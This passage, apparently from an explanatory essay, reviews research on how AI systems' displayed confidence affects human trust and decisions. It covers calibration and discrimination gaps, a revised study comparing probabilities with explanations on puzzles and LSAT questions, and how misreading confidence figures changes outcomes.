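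People could still learn from the outcome how far to trust the next displayed confidence. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that people judge confident errors especially harshly, and that cautious displays may be preferable. But high confidence had made the first ratings more favourable, so trust had further to fall and may not have ended lower. A display that deliberately understated its confidence would also be badly calibrated, and its users would spend time checking correct answers.

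### The gap between a model's confidence and its user's

Warren and colleagues measured ratings of accuracy, which can't be compared directly with how often the answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and checked both against whether the answers were correct. The calibration gap is the difference between the two calibration errors. If a model is 60% confident in each answer and 60% of its answers are right, its calibration error is 0. If people who read its explanations are 90% sure of each answer, their error is 0.30, so the gap is 0.30. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the model's confidence and people's confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

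Both gaps narrowed for three language models when the researchers chose the type of explanation according to the model's confidence, though people's calibration error generally remained higher than the model's. The researchers applied this rule to ratings they had already collected, so a test with a live system would be stronger evidence. But *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* shows that the wording of an answer can give users a better sense of how confident the model is, and it provides a way to measure how well that confidence is conveyed.

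### When a figure improves a choice

Better beliefs should lead to better decisions, at least when the displayed confidence separates good advice from bad. Suppose two advisers are each right 60% of the time, and a person working alone is right 50% of the time on every kind of question. The first adviser always reports 60% confidence. The second reports 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second adviser's confidence discriminates better between right and wrong advice. With the first adviser, the person does best by always following the advice, and gets 60% right. With the second, she can follow the advice at 90% and use her own judgement at 30%, and gets 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70% right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity" and reports that it can help people make better decisions.

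Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, tested whether people do benefit. They gave university students visual puzzles with one picture missing from a grid, and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone in these comparisons answered ten questions of one kind and earned money for each correct answer. One group solved the puzzles alone. All the other groups saw an AI's answers, six of them right and four wrong. Some also saw the probability that the AI gave to each option, and others saw an explanation. Each group had 20 people.

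| Support | Correct, visual puzzles | Wrong AI answers corrected | Correct, logic questions | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 37.5% | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| AI answer and explanation by a language model | 57.0% | 16.2% | 72.5% | 47.5% |
| AI answer and explanation by an expert | not tested | not tested | 55.5% | 36.2% |
| AI answer only | 53.5% | not given | 48.5% | 27.5% |

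*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* withdraws a claim from its first version, that displaying probabilities led to significantly better decisions on the visual puzzles than explanations did. Seeing the AI's answer clearly helped, since students who worked alone got only about 25% right, but nothing shown with the answer produced a significant further improvement. Accuracy with probabilities and with explanations differed by 3.5 percentage points, or seven answers out of 200.

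The statistics in the first version also gave reason for doubt. That version reported a significant difference across six groups, including students without AI and a calculated policy that had no participants of its own. A difference somewhere among these six does not show that probabilities beat explanations. The first version also gave the same test result for overall accuracy and for corrected errors, which are different outcomes.

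The result for the logic questions still held after the revision. Students did best with the language model's explanation, and the probabilities did not visibly help. Cohen and colleagues note that the model often gave wrong answers a very high probability, so students could not have used its probabilities to spot those errors. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities were more spread out. The selection of questions probably made the problem worse, because the researchers deliberately included four that the AI got wrong. Even a model with well-calibrated probabilities on ordinary questions would have looked overconfident on these ten.

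The logic questions also show that higher trust can accompany worse decisions. Students rated their trust at 4.00 out of 5 with probabilities and 3.80 with an expert's explanation, but they got fewer answers right with probabilities. In a separate study, 27 students answered visual puzzles before seeing the AI's answer, after seeing it, and again after an explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but did not raise their confidence in their own answers. The explanation then raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, while their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%.

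Students' own certainty also affected how they used the advice. When their first answer differed from the AI's, the students who were least sure of their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, while those who were most sure switched 36% of the time. Someone who is wrongly sure of their answer may therefore ignore even an excellent confidence display.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how well a program would have done if it accepted the AI's answer when the probabilities of the AI's top two options were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's answer. It would have got 69.5% of the visual puzzles right, compared with 60.5% for the students who saw the same probabilities. The revised paper treats this policy only as a benchmark, because it reuses those students' answers. Still, the result suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that the students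 did not fully use.

### What calibration can do for a reader who misreads

The same calibrated figures can lead to different results, depending on how the reader uses them. In the example of the adviser who reports 90% or 30%, a person who follows the adviser only when its figure is higher than her own chance of being right gets 70% of the questions right. If she takes any percentage as a sign that the adviser has checked its work, she always follows the adviser and gets 60%. If she wants near certainty before she relies on a machine, like the pedestrian who felt insecure at 95%, she never follows it and gets 50%.

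Some misreadings do less harm. Suppose she reads every figure as 15 points higher than it is. She takes 30% for 45%, but still decides correctly because 45% is below her own 50%. She would go wrong only on figures between 35% and 50%. People who get the scale wrong but the order right can still check the least certain answers first. So can many who misunderstand what the figure measures, because an answer they believe is 30% sourced seems to need checking more than one they believe is 85% sourced. A display that discriminates well can therefore help readers who don't benefit from its calibration, but only if they don't mistake the figure for something unrelated to the answer, such as the battery level.

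Adjusting the figure for the audience works only if everyone misreads it in the same direction. If half of the readers take 80% for 90% and the other half take it for 70%, lowering the display to 70% leads the first group to read it correctly as 80%, but the second group to read it as 60%. Explaining what the figure means is more promising, and Warren and colleagues recommend doing this and showing what the figure is based on. One interviewee suggested highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer, so users wouldn't have to guess where the error might be. For the car, the designer could display the probability that it will stop, since pedestrians act on that.

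Researchers can check whether such changes work by measuring the calibration gap with and without them. A fair test of people's decisions also has to include cases where the machine fails, use confidence figures from the machine itself, and let people choose whether to rely on it.
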